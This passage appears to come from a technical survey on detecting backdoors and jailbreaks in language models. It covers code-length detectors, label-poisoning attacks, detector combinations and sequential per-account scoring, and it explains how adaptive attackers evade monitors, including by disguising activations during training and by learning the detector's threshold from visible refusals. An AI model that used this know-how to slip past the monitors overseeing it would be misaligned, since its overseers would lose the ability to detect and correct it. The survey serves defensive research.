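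These theorems concern a client who inspects a model without access to a triggered input. A monitor that runs during use has an advantage, because the triggered input eventually reaches it. Christiano and colleagues study this case as a game. The attacker chooses a function, the trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker then alters the function on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must tell which pair it received.

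With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions of the permitted type can label in every possible way. The defender repeatedly learns a new function from a few of the given function's outputs, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the suspicious input, and checks whether the given function agrees. If an efficient algorithm can learn functions of the permitted type, an efficient defence exists. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, because an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide the change.

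One of the successful defences is a code-length detector. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives its answer at a leaf. If each input bit is a fair coin toss, the chance of reaching a particular leaf at depth k is 2^(−k), so the leaf's depth is its code length in bits. The defence flags any input that reaches a very deep leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 100,000 reaches a leaf at depth 27 or more.

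Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and depth b in the altered one. The trees then disagree on every input that follows both paths, and these inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of all inputs. If a backdoor changes very few outputs, a + b must therefore be large. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original tree, so b is usually large and the detector flags the trigger. The proof works because rare behaviour in a tree must have a long code. This is not true of logical formulas, and no one has shown it for neural networks.

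The trigger must also be random, because an attacker who could choose it before choosing the original function could make the two cases identical. Christiano and colleagues point out that nothing makes the trigger random when a model learns by itself to misbehave outside training. In that case, though, the developer has the whole training record, which might make detection easier.

An attacker who controls only training labels is weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule by rerunning the attacker's training procedure, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together for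 a learnable rule and stayed at chance for a hard one. But the defender needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which a one-class monitor doesn't have before the first attack.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input, but an attacker who knows the type and amount of noise can prepare for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) proves that for functions with no structure, recovering a clean model by querying a possibly corrupted one is no easier than learning from scratch.

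### Signals that fail for different reasons

Adaptive attacks have defeated detectors based on activations or reconstruction, including MagNet. One response is to add a detector that uses a different kind of signal, such as functional attribution, which perturbs the weights instead of examining activations. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. Flagging an input when either detector flags it at most doubles the false-positive rate, if both have the same rate. But even if their errors are ordinarily independent, an attacker trying to evade both may make them fail together, so the pair needs to be tested against such an attacker.

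A detector is harder to evade if looking normal makes the attack less effective. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector with this property, which summarises a model's internal refusal signal in 15 numbers and scores them by Mahalanobis distance. A jailbreak has to weaken refusal to succeed, and this tends to change the numbers. The strongest attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Total code length is not tied to harm in this way, which is a good reason to compute code lengths for a few relevant measurements instead of the whole activation.

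More computation at run time can also help the defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs a task in which an attacker can beat every ordinary defence within a given training budget, but cannot beat a defence that uses extra computation on each input. The task relies on encryption and is highly artificial, so it only shows that such an advantage is possible.

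### Retrained and secret coders

Keeping part of the detector secret can make evasion harder. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests an image detector against attackers who know everything about it except a secret key. The detection rate was 84% to 90% on three collections of small images, lower than against attackers who did not adapt to the detector.

A defender using a code-length monitor could hide the random starting point of its sparse autoencoder. This may conceal very little, since Suresh and colleagues found that autoencoders with different starting points produced almost the same distribution of energy scores. Replacing the coder regularly has the same weakness if each new one measures nearly the same thing. Refitting it on recent traffic could also make it score successful attacks as normal.

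Visible refusals also gradually reveal the detector, because each one shows the user which side of the threshold a request fell on. Hiding flags slows this, but also stops harmless users from contesting mistakes.

### Scoring an account's requests together

An operator can detect small deviations by adding up evidence over many requests. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that stops as soon as it has enough evidence, against an attacker who adapts after every observation. The average number of observations needed is roughly the required evidence divided by the smallest relative entropy available to the attacker.

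For example, if each request from an account adds 0.1 bits of evidence, the account would reach a 20-bit threshold after about 200 requests. The method does little against an attacker who needs only one successful request, or who spreads requests over many accounts that the operator can't link. It also accumulates evidence against harmless users whose writing is consistently unusual.

Joint scoring raised the average effectiveness rating from 0.93 to 0.97 in experiments by Keenan and colleagues, who compared test images with each other as well as with trusted images. They attribute part of the gain to anomalies that share a mechanism and so form clusters. An account that repeats one kind of attack might produce a similar cluster, but an account that tries many different attacks might not.

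### Keeping the monitor out of training

A developer whose monitor flags bad behaviour may want to train the model until the flags stop. This could make the monitor useless, because training rewards hiding the behaviour as much as removing it. In the backdoor experiments by Keenan and colleagues, training that disguised the activations made both Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder unreliable, although the backdoor still worked every time.

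The safest rule is never to use the monitor's score in the training loss or as a reward. Using the score indirectly also creates pressure to evade the monitor, though usually much less. Choosing the lowest-scoring of 16 versions of a model applies at most 4 bits of selection, while a training run can respond to the score at every step. A developer who wants to train on one detector's output should keep a second detector out of all training and selection decisions and use it only to check the result.

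### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should state what the attacker knows and controls, and report results for attacks designed to evade the detector separately from those for fixed attacks. Suresh and colleagues tested their feature count on jailbreaks from an existing public collection, so their results don't show how well the count would work against an attacker trying to keep it low.

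Detection rates should be reported with false-positive rates on comparable harmless inputs. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) describes a detector that, on a Llama model, caught every attack of two adaptive kinds but only 65% of those designed to minimise its score. Of these score-minimising attacks, 30% still succeeded. In another test, the detector stopped every attack but also every harmless input of the same form, so it was not telling the two apart. Reporting only an AUROC is not enough either, since Tramèr could not derive a useful bound on robustness from papers that did so.

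The effort behind an attack matters as much as its success rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that more than 1,700 hours of testing on their final system produced no single jailbreak that answered all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. They also say that experts outside the official programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find such jailbreaks for an earlier version.

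Even large tests can leave considerable uncertainty about which system is more robust. In the same work, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a system that checked prompts and replies separately, and two in 226,000 queries to one that checked each reply together with its prompt. The second rate is less than half the first, but if the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities would be found in the second.
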